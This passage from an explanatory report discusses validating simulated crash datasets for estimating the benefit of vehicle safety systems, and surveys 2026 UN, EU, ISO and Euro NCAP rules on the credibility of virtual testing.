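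The four metrics in the case study would not be enough for a collision warning or a driver monitoring system, because they describe only the cars' movements and the likely injuries. As in the earlier example of late braking, two generators could match on all four and still give different results for a system that shortens drivers' glances. The developer would have to add glances to the metrics and check that the generator responds correctly when glances change.

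An automated driving system is even harder to assess, because the case study compares crashes without the system and so does not test how other drivers would react to an automated car.

A transparent model that fails can still be useful, because the analyst can often find out why. The bins show which crashes are missing or too common, and the model's rules may explain the error. Wu and colleagues, for example, traced the two significant mismatches in their generated crashes to the car-following rule. With a neural network, the bins would also show the mismatch, but the developer would have to look for the cause by changing the training data or the network and retesting.

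A dataset that fails a similarity check is sometimes still good enough to compare two designs, as the SHRP2 near-crashes were for the early and late versions of AEB. This works only if the error affects both designs about equally. The brake-light model can't handle stationary cars, so it couldn't be used to compare how two AEB systems respond to them.

### What regulators ask for

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

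*ADS* (2026), an entry on the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, describes an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote. It would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. According to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by the simulation company rFpro, the draft rules also required estimates of numerical error and an explanation of any discrepancy between simulated and real results.

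According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told a UN session in March that the drafts rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A manufacturer that used an equivalence test would therefore probably have to justify its own tolerances.

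The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 sets parameters for the traffic scenarios and criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. The European Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). For driver assistance, a UN regulation on systems that control steering and speed has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

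Credibility and representativeness are different requirements. A highly credible simulator might predict the impact speed of every test crash to within 1 km/h, but its estimate of the benefit of AEB would still be wrong if severe crashes were twice as common in the simulated set as on the road. In May 2026, Wu described a lack of standardised validation criteria and regulatory guidance on representativeness. This gap is less of a problem for approval, a form of safety assurance, than for estimating benefit.

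More detailed rules may follow. Participants at a May 2026 workshop discussed general rules for virtual testing and still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists simulation credibility as a subject of the draft guidance on the new UN rules.

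ISO 21934 covers the use of simulation to estimate the benefit of safety systems. Its first part, published in 2021, is a technical report, which provides information but does not set requirements.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European buyers, tests AEB in a fixed set of scenarios. Wu reports that Euro NCAP's plans for 2030 put more emphasis on avoiding crashes and driving safely. A fixed set suits comparisons between cars because every car faces the same situations. To estimate how many injuries a better rating would prevent, an analyst would also need to know how common each situation is.

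A duty to document a tool's limitations could be harder to fulfil with learned generators, though it does not in itself rule them out. The developer of the 2024 rear-end model can read from its rules that drivers brake but never steer. Liu and colleagues discovered only by running the learned model in Leeds that its vehicles never went faster than 36 km/h. A manufacturer using such a model would have to search for limitations like this before documenting them.
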